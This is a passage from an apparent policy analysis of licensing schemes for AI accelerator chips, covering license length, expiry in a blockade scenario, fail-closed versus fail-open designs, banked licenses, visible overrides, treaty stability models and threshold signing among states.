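The random number prevents the owner from reusing a license. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about one in ten trillion trillion.

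### Petrie's two designs and Foster's six-month license

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier described a simpler version for chips that already exist. The license is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a license number and the number of clock cycles (the basic time steps of a chip's operation) that the license allows. In the paper's example, the license allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second, about an H100's top speed, would use up in just under six days.

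In this version, the chip permanently records the highest license number it has used and rejects any license whose number isn't higher, so it doesn't need a random number. But the secure memory for this record may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, so Petrie suggests making each license allow more use. If a chip had room to record 100 licenses over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days. Daily licenses would need room for more than 1,800.

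Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that a firmware update could bring it to new and previously sold chips within a year. He thought this would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. The mining limits had to detect what kind of work a chip was doing, while a license only has to count cycles.

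His 2025 design, intended for new chips, spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential step, such as sending a packet of data left or right. It also produces its own random numbers and keeps its own allowance. A block without permission does not carry out its step, which spoils the chip's results.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of them. According to Ansari, this kind of off-switch has no working prototype yet.

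Renewing these licenses would take more work. If every block needs its own license, a fleet of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each needs a billion signatures per round of renewals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also estimates that each chip would have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers. This could worry staff at an air-gapped site, who would need to be sure that the numbers contained no secrets.

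In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk about AI legislation, Foster described a much longer-lasting license, which the owner would renew every six months. At each startup, the chip would check the license against a trusted timer, and it would not boot if the license had expired. Foster believes Nvidia's modules already contain a suitable timer. He also sees each renewal as a chance to make owners report how they are using their chips.

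In Foster's description, the chip checks its license only at startup, so it could keep working after the license expires, until a crash or power cut forces it to restart. A designer could prevent this by having the chip check the timer while it runs, and the calculations below assume that it does.

All three versions depend on the chip resisting tampering. Tampering should be hardest in the 2025 design, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip.

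### How fast a fleet would stop

Suppose that each license lasts T days and that the owner renews it every r days, which restores the full T days. When renewals stop, each chip has between T − r and T days left. If the renewal dates fall evenly across a fleet of N chips, the number still running on day t, between day T − r and day T, is

N × (T − t) / r.

All N chips run until day T − r, and none run after day T. The average chip lasts T − r/2 days.

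In the blockade scenario, the seller state stops issuing licenses to the buyer state's 100,000 accelerators on day 0. The table shows how many would still be running, ignoring ordinary breakdowns.

| Day | One-day licenses | 180-day licenses, renewal at expiry | 180-day licenses, renewal every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 99,444 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 0 | 83,333 | 100,000 |
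| 90 | 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 150 | 0 | 16,667 | 100,000 |
| 165 | 0 | 8,333 | 50,000 |
| 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one-day licenses, half the fleet stops within 12 hours and the rest within 24. Expiry is nearly as fast as a disable signal, and it also stops chips in air-gapped military sites, which a signal would probably not reach. One-day licenses are realistic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes one or two licenses a day in its calculations, although Petrie suggests making licenses valid for several days to allow for network failures.

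With 180-day licenses that owners renew only at expiry, the buyer state loses about 556 chips a day from the start. If it needs 40,000 chips to run its existing AI services and uses the rest for training, it can keep all the services running until day 108 by moving them to the chips with the most time left. Renewing the licenses every 30 days would extend this to day 168. One-day licenses would give the buyer state a little over 14 hours.

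Early renewal also gives the buyer state advance warning. If owners renew every 30 days, the first refusals come on day 0, when every chip still has at least 150 days left on its license. Owners who wait until expiry see the first refusals just as the first chips stop.

The spread of expiry dates also matters, because the seller state chooses when to act. If the whole fleet renewed on the same day, and only at expiry, the seller could refuse renewals starting the day before, and all 100,000 chips would stop a day later. But scattered expiry dates would make training difficult, since a job running on 10,000 chips with 180-day licenses would lose a chip about every 26 minutes. The buyer could avoid most of this disruption by giving all the chips in a data center the same renewal date and spreading the dates across data centers.

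The seller can't recall a license that a chip has already accepted, unless the chip also obeys disable commands. The seller could start issuing shorter licenses before a crisis, but owners would notice the change and have some warning.

A long license protects the buyer only if nothing else on the chip expires sooner. The flexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues includes an option to block chips that haven't installed a firmware update in about three months. A chip with that rule and a 180-day license could stop after about 90 days without an update. The 2025 design raises a similar problem if it mixes types of security block, since some might need a license every day and others every month. The chip can't work properly without nearly all its blocks, so it would stop when the shortest license expired.

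### The same grace period for smugglers

If the 1,000 diverted chips carry the same licenses as the lawful ones and keep them when they move, they stop on the same schedule, so a longer license gives the smuggler as much extra time as it gives the lawful owner. With 180-day licenses, the diverted chips run for another 165 days on average if their last owner renewed every 30 days, or 90 days if the owner renewed only at expiry. With one-day licenses, they run for another half a day on average.

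Even so, a long license greatly shortens the time a smuggled chip can run. A diverted chip that needs no license would run for about three years, and 165 days is about 15% of that. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 chips every month. Without licenses, about 36,000 diverted chips would eventually be running at any one time, compared with about 5,500 under 180-day licenses renewed monthly and fewer than 20 under one-day licenses.

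A six-month limit might be enough to ruin the black market, since few buyers would pay gray-market prices for a chip that would soon stop working. It is much less useful in an emergency, because chips could keep running for up to six months after the decision to stop them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the example of a leading developer discovering that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop bioweapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development. People who want licenses for emergency pauses therefore have reason to prefer short ones, which are also the most dangerous to a buyer state.

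These figures also assume that the issuer finds out about the diversion. Aarne and Petrie propose refusing renewal once chips are known to be in malicious hands. Until then, a front company can keep applying for licenses on the smuggler's behalf. If each application required a location check or a recent inspection, monthly renewals would give the issuer 12 chances a year, instead of two, to notice missing chips. After the issuer noticed, the chips would still run until their last licenses expired.

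### A power cut during the blockade

In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance resets to zero every time the chip powers on, so the owner has to fetch new licenses after each restart. This is a nuisance in peacetime. During the blockade, the owner could not get new licenses, so a momentary loss of power would permanently stop a chip that had 170 days left.

The seller state could exploit this by attacking the electricity supply. If it damaged a substation and the data center's batteries and generators failed to take over, every accelerator in the building would lose its allowance. Engineers might restore the power within hours but could not restart the chips. A country under blockade may also be short of fuel for its generators.

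Ordinary restarts would do similar damage more slowly. Suppose crashes, repairs and local power faults restart each chip at random, once every 60 days on average. With 180-day licenses and monthly renewal, only about 61,000 of the 100,000 chips would still be running on day 30, 22,000 on day 90 and 8,000 on day 150. Without restarts, all 100,000 would still be running on day 150. Owners could reduce the losses by postponing updates and leaving broken parts in place, since replacing one chip may mean turning off the others in the same server.

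The reset to zero would be very effective against smuggling, however. Nobody can easily ship a server to another country without unplugging it, so the 1,000 diverted chips would arrive with no allowance. The lawful chips could run for months as long as they stayed in place and kept their power. The relocation lock on a Japanese machine tool works in much the same way, stopping the machine only if someone moves it. The reset wouldn't stop a prohibited user who took over a running data center or rented its chips from abroad.

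A chip with Foster's license can restart after a power cut as long as the license is still valid, because whether it may start depends on the timer and the expiry date. In the 2024 design, a power cut wastes whatever remains of the license in use, and the chip needs a spare license to restart. Both designs also let a smuggler unplug a chip, move it and use the rest of its licenses.

A designer could try to make the allowance survive a power cut. Petrie explains that this would require memory that the chip can rewrite but outsiders can't. A small backup battery might also work. Either would preserve the allowance when a lawful owner has a blackout, but also when a smuggler moves the chip.

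### Allowances that count work

A license can run out with time or with use. O'Gara and colleagues list measures a chip could use, including hours, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved. Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles because they roughly track time in use and every AI chip can count them. The 2025 design counts operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving each chip a fixed budget of arithmetic operations.

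An allowance of operations runs out faster in a war if the chips work harder. One that lasts 180 days at half capacity lasts only 90 at full capacity. A government might well want full capacity during a blockade, to plan supply routes or search intercepted messages. The buyer state shouldn't rely on the number of days in its contract if that number assumes peacetime use.

But owners can save a budget of operations by leaving chips idle. Suppose the fleet has 180-day allowances that owners renew every 30 days, so the average chip has enough left for 165 days of normal work. If the buyer state stops training and runs its services on 40,000 chips at a time, rotating them as their allowances run low, the services can continue for about 412 days. If the licenses expired by date, the services would begin to fail after day 168, because the idle chips' licenses would run out too. In the 2025 design,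 the idle chips would have to stay powered on to keep their allowances.

Smugglers could save operations in the same way, by using their 1,000 chips only for the most valuable work or by keeping some idle for months before selling them. An expiration date on the license prevents this.

Counting work also shows the issuer how heavily the chips are being used. If a military data center normally needs a new license every month and suddenly needs one every two weeks, the seller state can tell that it has become busier. Renewals on fixed dates don't reveal this.

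### Licenses banked in advance

A buyer state could protect itself by stockpiling licenses before a crisis. Petrie lists this as a potential attack on his 2024 design because it lets owners keep running their chips after a regulator has stopped approving them. He proposes that chips send signed reports of the licenses they have used, so that the regulator can withhold new licenses from an owner who is stockpiling them.

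A lawful buyer that fears a blockade can protect itself by stockpiling licenses. Each license works on only one chip, so the buyer can't use its stockpile to run other chips. But if the spare licenses are stored in the chip's own memory, anyone who steals the chip gets them too. A year's worth would let a smuggler run the chip for an extra year.

The spares could instead stay in a sealed safe at the data center. Suppose the chips run on 30-day licenses, which owners renew only when they expire, and the safe holds another 12 for each chip. Inspectors visit regularly to check the seals and count the chips. When the blockade begins, the buyer state opens the safe, and its chips can run for another 360 to 390 days. The 1,000 diverted chips have only their current licenses, so they stop within 30 days.

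This works only if nobody can secretly copy the licenses, because a thief who had both a chip and its spare licenses could run it for another 360 days. The seals and inspections therefore have to cover the storage devices as well as the chips. The buyer also needs to know that the stored licenses are genuine. It can check their signatures with the issuer's public key before sealing the safe, and test a few at random by loading them.

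The owner would have to use the oldest license first, because a chip in the 2024 design rejects any license with a lower number than one it has already used. Each month the owner could take the oldest license from the safe and the issuer could add a new one. The signed reports that Petrie proposed to prevent stockpiling could then keep the stock at 12, because the issuer would add a license only after the chip had used one.

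A more automatic arrangement could use a trusted module inside the data center, which Foster proposes for catching smugglers. The module times each chip's answer to a challenge, and an answer within 10 microseconds shows that the chip is within about a mile. The module could also hold the spare licenses and release one only to a chip that passed this test. The buyer state would have to be sure that the seller couldn't command the module to stop releasing licenses. Nobody appears to have designed such a system yet.

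Some types of license can't be banked. Petrie's 2024 design has a variant, for chips without suitable secure memory, in which the chip makes a new random request at each startup. The issuer can't sign an answer to a request that the chip hasn't made yet. The main version of the 2025 design also uses random numbers and has the same problem. It could accept several licenses in a row and build up a large allowance, but would lose that allowance in a power cut.

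The 2025 design also has a variant without random numbers, in which each security block combines its identity number with a count of the licenses it has used. The issuer can predict the next count, so it could in principle sign licenses years ahead. Signing ahead would help only if every block on the chip worked this way, because blocks that use random numbers would still need fresh licenses.

| Type of license | Can the issuer sign spares in advance? | What a power cut does |
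|---|---|---|
| 2024 firmware, numbered licenses | Yes | Wastes the license in use, but spares still work |
| 2024 firmware, random request at startup | No | Stops the chip until it gets a new license |
| 2025 security blocks, random numbers | No | Stops the chip until it gets new licenses |
| 2025 security blocks, counters | In principle | Wastes the allowance, but spares still work |
| Foster's license with a timer | Yes, with later dates | Nothing until the license expires |

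A buyer can bank licenses only if the issuer agrees in peacetime, and an issuer that values its power over the buyer may refuse. It could also have a legitimate reason to refuse, because a year of spare licenses would protect a buyer state under blockade but also one that had broken an AI treaty and wanted to finish a forbidden training run. The other parties to a treaty would therefore want to know exactly how many spares each state held. Petrie and colleagues point out that proving that no license exists is much harder than proving that one does, which a state can do simply by showing it.

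The right size for the stock depends on whom the licenses are meant to restrain. If the targets are only smugglers, a sealed stock could last for years without weakening enforcement much, because smugglers would have no access to it. If the licenses are also meant to restrain the buyer state, each month's worth of stored licenses gives that state another month in which it could break the rules and keep computing.

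## What a chip does when its license lapses

Designers choose what a chip does when its license expires. It can stop (fail-closed), keep running (fail-open), or do something in between, such as run slowly.

Web browsers face the same choice. A secure website identifies itself with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority, and the browser can ask the authority whether it has since revoked the certificate. When no answer comes, Firefox has traditionally accepted the certificate because these checks fail so often, according to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*. An attacker who controls the connection can therefore use a revoked certificate by blocking the answer, as the web security blog ImperialViolet (2012) explains.

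ImperialViolet (2011) warned that if browsers failed closed, rejecting any certificate they couldn't check for revocation, a six-hour outage at a certificate authority could disable large parts of the web. It preferred certificates that last only a few days, with no revocation checks. AI chips with expiring licenses would work in much the same way, but their designers still have to decide what the chips do when a license expires.

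### What the chip can know

A chip that receives no new license can't detect why. A ship's anchor may have cut its cable, the seller state may have stopped signing licenses, or a smuggler may have disconnected it from the network. Better firmware wouldn't help much, because the owner controls everything that reaches the chip and can imitate a broken network.

The chip has to treat a signed refusal from the issuer the same way it treats no reply. If a refusal stopped the chip at once while no reply gave it another month, a smuggler would throw the refusal away. If the chip were more lenient after a refusal, a hostile issuer would send nothing. A refusal is still useful to the buyer state, which could show it to other governments as proof that the seller had cut it off.

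A license with an expiry date also depends on the chip's clock. If chips kept running after their clocks broke, smugglers would break the clocks, but if the chips stopped, a dead battery could disable a lawful chip during a blockade. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests comparing the several clocks that an AI chip probably has, because a disagreement may reveal tampering, though it may also be an ordinary fault.

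An attempt to open the chip is better evidence of misuse than a lapsed license. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion to the flexHEG proposal, describes enclosures with a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. The device could then erase its secret keys or destroy the chip with a voltage surge.

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists unauthorized relocation, tampering and license expiration as reasons for a chip to make itself inoperable. If the chip is disabled permanently, an expired license shouldn't be on that list. Tampering is at least some evidence of wrongdoing by the owner, but the issuer can make a license expire even when the owner has done nothing wrong.

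*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, includes an even stricter option. The chip would carry a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the chip, and a circuit that would prevent ignition only while it had power. A smuggler then couldn't defeat the sensors by draining the battery, because losing power would destroy the chip. But in the blockade scenario, the seller state could destroy lawful accelerators by attacking the power supply and waiting for the backup batteries to run down.

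The later proposal by Petrie and colleagues is safer for buyers in one respect. Nobody can trigger its tamper response remotely, because that response is separate from the processor that handles licenses.

### From a full stop to normal running

The table shows what would still run in the blockade scenario after every license lapsed. As before, the buyer state uses 40,000 of its 100,000 accelerators to run existing AI services and 60,000 to train new models. The speed and cluster limits are invented.

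| What the chip does | The buyer state's 100,000 chips | The 1,000 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Nothing runs | Nothing runs |
| Runs at a tenth of its speed | The work of 10,000 chips | The work of 100 chips |
| Works only in clusters of up to 64 | All services run, but no large training jobs | Existing models run, and small ones can train |
| Runs only approved workloads | Approved services run | Approved services run |
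| Runs normally and keeps a record | Everything runs | Everything runs |

Shutting the chip down completely enforces the license most strongly, but it also does lawful owners the most harm. Petrie's 2025 off-switch does this. Each of its security blocks is what *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls a "deadman's switch", after the controls that stop a train if the driver lets go. A designer could reduce the harm by giving owners an hour's warning to save their work, which would barely weaken enforcement.

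Several proposals would allow a slowdown instead of a shutdown. O'Gara and colleagues mention reduced capacity, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions "severe slowdowns". Nvidia already sells software that does something similar for virtual machines, which let several users share a physical computer. According to Nvidia, an unlicensed virtual machine starts with full graphics power. After 20 minutes, the software limits the machine's frame rate and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general computations on its chips. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working.

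Most AI programs for Nvidia's chips depend on CUDA, so AI work slows and then stops completely. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* explains that the restrictions end once the machine gets a license. They apply to the virtualization software, so they are not evidence that Nvidia can disable a chip whose owner uses it without that software.

Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum speed that nobody could take away, but they find it hard to choose the level. A minimum that is too high leaves the license little power to enforce anything, while one that is too low is almost useless as a guarantee. At a tenth of normal speed, the buyer state in the blockade could do only a quarter of the work its services need. At 40%, it could keep the services going if it stopped training. But at that speed, a state that wanted to break an AI treaty could still use the whole fleet to complete a forbidden training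 run in seven and a half months instead of three.

A limit on cluster size better separates running a model from training a leading one, because running a model usually takes far fewer chips. Petrie and colleagues propose this limit as one of several "baseline rulesets", the permissions a chip falls back on when its license or current rules expire. They compare a baseline ruleset to a bill of rights for computing.

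To apply the limit, each device has to identify the others it is working with. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a device encrypts the data it sends out and gives the key only to approved partners. A chip without a license could be limited to 63 partners. The chip would also need a limit on how much data its cluster exchanges with the outside world, or an owner could join many small clusters into a large one.

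The limit applies to each cluster, not to the whole country, so the buyer state could divide its fleet into more than 1,500 clusters and keep using every chip. Its army could still plan supply routes. The seller state could stop large training runs but little else. The smuggler could also use all 1,000 chips by splitting them into about 16 clusters, which is enough to run a stolen model for hacking but not to train a leading one. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the limit at roughly what malicious actors could get anyway from consumer chips. A lower limit would inconvenience lawful owners without denying malicious actors much.

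Petrie and colleagues' other proposed baseline is a list of workloads that stay approved forever. An authority would sign specific tasks as safe, such as a common scientific simulation or running a certain model with certain safeguards, and the chip would perform them with or without a license. Most chips used for running models might then never need a license, and owners would apply for one only to develop new models.

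In the blockade, a hospital's approved model would keep working. A military model for searching intercepted messages probably wouldn't, since the buyer would have had to show it to the seller's regulator in peacetime, and the regulator might have refused to approve it. This would spare civilians but also let the seller aim a shutdown more precisely at the army. Permanent approval also creates a safety risk, because people may discover only years later that an approved model is dangerous.

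Like the safeguards on disable commands, both baselines have to be in a part of the device that no update can change. Petrie and Aarne consider it a major drawback that nobody could then repair a security flaw in the baseline without the owner's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie expect early flexHEG devices to lack baselines because baselines are so difficult to build. They also doubt that major states would accept a baseline in place of a license if it shut them out of advanced AI development indefinitely.

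The mildest response is to let the chip run normally and record that it had no license. The record would be signed, and the device would sit in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows damage if opened but doesn't disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that they could be deployed in one to three years. Some Cold War seals reportedly proved breakable, but opening thousands of accelerators without leaving a trace would be much harder than opening one.

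With such chips, the buyer state would lose nothing in the blockade. The record could still help enforce a treaty at data centers that inspectors visit, but it would do nothing about the 1,000 diverted chips, because smugglers wouldn't give inspectors access to them.

### An override that everyone can see

A fail-closed chip could also have an emergency override. The buyer state could use it at any time to run its chips without licenses, but not secretly. In the blockade, the buyer state would use the override on day 0 and keep all 100,000 chips running. Other governments would find out within, say, a day.

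Making the override visible is harder than making it work. The chips would have to send regular signed messages that the override is off, because the owner could block a message announcing that it is on. Other governments would treat missing messages as a warning. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar "all OK" signal for detecting tampering, and investigating any accelerator that fails to send it on time.

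A cut cable would then look like an override, so foreign governments would face the same ambiguity as the chip. Unlike the chip, they can call the buyer state or send inspectors to investigate.

A smuggler might not care who noticed the override being used, so it must not work on diverted chips without outside authorization. The override could require a code from the buyer state's government, though this leaves open who would hold the keys. The 1,000 diverted chips would then stop when their licenses expired, unless that government was helping the smuggler.

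No one appears to have published a proposal for an override of this kind in AI chips. It is an inference from proposals made for other purposes. Petrie and colleagues come closest with their "binding commitments", in which a state locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period. States would promise to renew these commitments some time before they ran out, so the others would have some warning if a state was about to leave. But the departing state would have to wait for the period to end, which is little use to a country whose licenses have just stopped.

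*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a rule with similar logic. It would require states to keep large groups of AI chips in declared facilities, but in an emergency they could move chips and notify the treaty body as soon as practicable. The body would then verify the move.

Some IBM mainframes offer a commercial precedent. *Capacity BackUp*, part of an IBM manual, explains that their owners can activate reserve processors for up to 90 days after a disaster. The contract lets IBM verify that customers follow its terms. On an older model, the machine slowed down after the emergency period unless the customer had switched off the extra capacity, according to IBM's technical guide. A company can bill or sue a customer, but governments have fewer ways to make each other comply.

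For an AI treaty, the override would replace prevention with detection. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) examines why detection may not deter a state that expects to gain more from cheating than it loses by being caught. The possible responses it considers are world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Ikle wrote in a 1961 article, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), that "detecting violations is not enough."

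Suppose a state uses the override for a forbidden training run that takes 90 days. If the other members notice after one day, they have 89 days to impose sanctions, resume their own training or threaten the data center. If the run takes only three days, they may be unable to do anything useful before it ends. The draft treaty calls this "breakout", meaning an attempt to build a superintelligence before anyone can stop it. An override would therefore be much safer if treaty members could respond before a violator finished its run.

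In the blockade, the seller state has already used many of its penalties, so it could do little more to punish the override. That is acceptable if the licenses were meant only to stop smuggling, since the buyer state has done nothing wrong, but it is a serious weakness if they were also meant to hold the buyer to a treaty.

### Checking the rules or enforcing them on the chip

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of AI treaty. In a verification-only agreement, chips help states prove they are following the rules, and if one state breaks them, the others retaliate. In a rule-enforcing agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and the participating states must jointly approve any change to the chips' rules.

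With the first kind, a seller state has nothing to withhold, so all 100,000 chips would keep running through the blockade. With the second kind, the chips could stop if the rules expired and the other states refused to sign new ones.

To find out when states would keep to an agreement, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states in an AI race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Breaking it restarts the race, and winning the race is worth V. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If c is the risk of catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins when there is no catastrophe, then breaking it doesn't pay as long as

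V × (1 − c) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie's example assumes that winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo (V) and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% (c). Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.35 × p, where p is the first defector's chance of winning. This is less than the status quo's value of 1 if p is below about 74%. They conclude that an agreement could hold if V is at most 1.5, c is at least 10%, and p is at most about 75%. Their main text says V must be "at least" 1.5, but their appendix says "at most". The appendix must be right, because states have more reason to break the agreement when winning is worth more.

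The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the figure because they expect an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous and because they also count lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers. Their value for winning is closer to a guess. They say it could be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, or near 1 if states mainly wanted to keep what they had.

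The result depends heavily on that guess, as the formula shows:

| Value of winning (V) | Risk of catastrophe (c) | The agreement holds if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, even an equal chance of winning is enough to make breaking the agreement worthwhile.

The kind of agreement matters mainly because it changes p. If the agreement relies only on verification, the other state can abandon the rules as soon as it notices a violation, so the first defector gains little and p stays near 50%. If the rules are enforced, a state that has secretly found a way around them can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked. With V at 1.5 and c at 10%, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.74 if p were 55% under verification and 1.08 if p were 80% under enforcement, so only the state under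 enforced rules would be tempted to break them.

Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification-only agreements would probably be more stable, provided that following the rules actually prevents the dangers. The main drawback is that such an agreement could collapse suddenly, because every state would have many unrestricted chips ready for the most dangerous work. Enforced rules would also be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond, a scenario Aarne and Petrie didn't find very plausible in April 2025.

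A visible override would make a rule-enforcing agreement more like a verification-only one. If one state found a way around the rules, its rival could unlock its own chips the same day instead of staying bound by them. That should lower p, but it would also make the agreement more likely to collapse suddenly.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot. In it, a state either keeps the agreement or breaks it, although real violations range from refusing an inspection to building a secret data center. The risk of catastrophe also stays the same however far ahead a state gets, even though a state with a large lead could slow down and be careful.

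The paper also points out that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p in the paper's main example would fall from 74% to about 68%.

The model also omits a seller state that can withhold licenses. The power to disable chips this way could weaken the treaty it was meant to enforce, because a buyer that feared losing its chips in an unrelated dispute would value the agreement less. If staying in were worth only 0.8 to that buyer, and it could leave with chips that needed no license, the limit would fall to about 59%.

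But under a treaty that gives no one the power to disable chips, a government could claim to have lost 1,000 accelerators and secretly put them to work, and other states would have no way to tell whether it was lying. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding operating licenses to a verification-only agreement so that other states could be confident the missing chips would stop working. Someone would then have to issue licenses for all the other chips as well.

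## Who holds the keys

Published license schemes give little detail on who should sign the licenses. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the compute provider periodically authorize chips, which would make one company the issuer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* leaves renewals to governments or an international body. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves the question out of scope. The choice of signer matters to a buyer state at least as much as the length of the license, because only someone who can refuse a renewal can use the license as a weapon.

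Suppose the accelerators in the blockade scenario have 30-day licenses, which owners renew at expiry, and a regulator in the seller state holds the only key. If the regulator refuses all renewals from day 0, half of the buyer state's 100,000 chips stop by day 15 and the rest by day 30. The 1,000 diverted chips stop on the same schedule. To protect the lawful chips, the designers could give the key to the buyer state or divide the power to sign among several states.

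### How several states can sign one license

In threshold signing, any t of n key holders can together sign a license. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that checks such signatures on firmware updates, and a chip could check licenses the same way. The device stores a list of authorized signers and their public keys. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, then goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who isn't on the list or whom it has already counted, and checks the other signatures against the stored keys. It accepts the file as soon as it finds t valid signatures.

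Another way is to split a single private key into pieces. The standard method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows a different point on the line, any two holders can work out the key but one can't. To require four holders, the designer uses a curve that takes four points to determine.

If a signing key is split into pieces, whoever puts them together has the whole key and could keep a copy. Cryptographers have found ways for each holder to compute part of a signature instead, so that nobody ever has the whole key. The combined signature looks like an ordinary one, so the chip needs only one public key. This would suit Petrie's 2025 off-switch, because a fleet of 100,000 chips could need a billion signatures per renewal, and separate signatures from four states would raise that to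 four billion.

No government could consider so many requests by hand, so each would presumably run a computer that signs them automatically unless the chip is on that government's list of refusals.

### The trade-off

If r of the n holders refuse to sign, n − r are left. They can still issue a license as long as n − r is at least t. The smallest number of refusals that stops renewals is therefore

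n − t + 1.

But any t holders who collude can license anyone, including a smuggler or a state that is breaking a treaty. Blocking a license takes n − t + 1 of the n holders, so with n fixed, lowering t makes a license harder to withhold but also makes it easier to license a violator.

| Rule with six holders | Refusals that stop renewals | Colluding holders who can license a violator |
|---|---|---|
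| Any one can sign (t = 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Any four can sign (t = 4) | 3 | 4 |
| All six must sign (t = 6) | 1 | 6 |

If a rule change needs t of n votes, a state needs n − t + 1 votes to block it by itself, one more than Aarne and Petrie write. Under a four-of-six rule, a state with two votes can't block a change, because the holders of the other four can still sign it.

A single issuer can wrongly refuse a lawful buyer or wrongly approve a violator on its own. Under the four-of-six rule, the first mistake takes at least three holders and the second takes at least four. How much this helps depends on whether the holders decide independently. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful buyer and a 10% chance of wrongly approving a violator. If they decide independently, the chance that the group refuses the lawful buyer is about 1.6%, and the chance that it approves the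 violator is about 0.1%. If they always follow the most powerful member, both chances go back to 10%.

Requiring all six issuers to sign, or only one of them, is in one respect worse than having a single issuer. The first rule carries a 47% chance that at least one issuer wrongly refuses, and the second carries the same chance that at least one approves the violator.

### Any four of six countries

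Foster gave the four-of-six rule as an example in the same talk where he described six-month licenses. Six countries would each have a key, and any four could issue a license. He didn't name the six, but he spoke of the "six or eight countries" that control the chokepoints in making advanced chips and mentioned Dutch, French, German, Korean and Japanese contributions.

Foster thinks the rest of the free world won't accept an American president deciding alone who may run AI chips. He says scientists he knows in Europe and Asia now mistrust the US government more than he would ever have believed. He also hopes sharing the keys would give AI safety conferences something real to negotiate, namely the conditions for getting a license.

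Under his rule, renewals stop only if three key holders refuse them. That would help a country like Malaysia in a quarrel with Washington. If the United States wanted the buyer to cancel a port deal with a rival power, as in the earlier example of peacetime pressure, it would have to persuade two other key holders to refuse renewals, and they might well say no. But the United States already presses its allies to join its export controls, so their refusals might not be fully independent.

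Washington would give up some enforcement in return, which Congress might not like. If American investigators found the 1,000 diverted chips but only one other government believed the evidence, the remaining four could keep renewing the licenses.

### Allies and rivals

Sharing the keys gives much less protection to a buyer state outside the alliance. Foster wants to keep the technology from China, Russia and Iran, and he wants "the trusted democracies of the world" to control the licenses. If six allies agree to cut off a country, they can do it whether the rule requires one signature, four or six. In the blockade, the country's 100,000 chips would stop by day 30, just as they would with a single issuer.

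The table shows what happens under a four-of-six rule when rival blocs hold the keys and each bloc acts together.

| Who holds the six keys | Can the seller's bloc stop the buyer's chips? | Can the buyer's bloc license itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's bloc 6 | Yes | No |
| Seller's bloc 4, buyer's bloc 2 | Yes | No |
| Seller's bloc 3, buyer's bloc 3 | Yes | No |
| Seller's bloc 2, buyer's bloc 4 | No | Yes |
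| Seller's bloc 2, buyer's bloc 2, neutral states 2 | With one neutral state's help | With both neutral states' help |

In the first four rows, the buyer is safe from sabotage only if its own bloc can sign licenses, but then the bloc can also license work that a treaty forbids. When there are only two blocs, no choice of t avoids this problem. Adding neutral holders can avoid it if they refuse to help with either sabotage or a treaty violation.

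But a neutral state may later take a side, and states may disagree about who is neutral. India might be acceptable to both sides in one dispute and to neither in the next. A neutral state with a deciding vote could also demand something in return for it.

### A license from any one major state

Aarne and Petrie mention a rule under which a license from any one of a set of major states is enough to keep a chip running. They suggest it as a protection against abuse, since all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped.

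Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold a key. If the United States refuses to renew a Gulf state's licenses, the Gulf state can ask China or the EU. If either agrees, the chips keep running, although China may want something in return. The rule should still keep a terrorist group from getting licenses, since none of the three would want to grant them.

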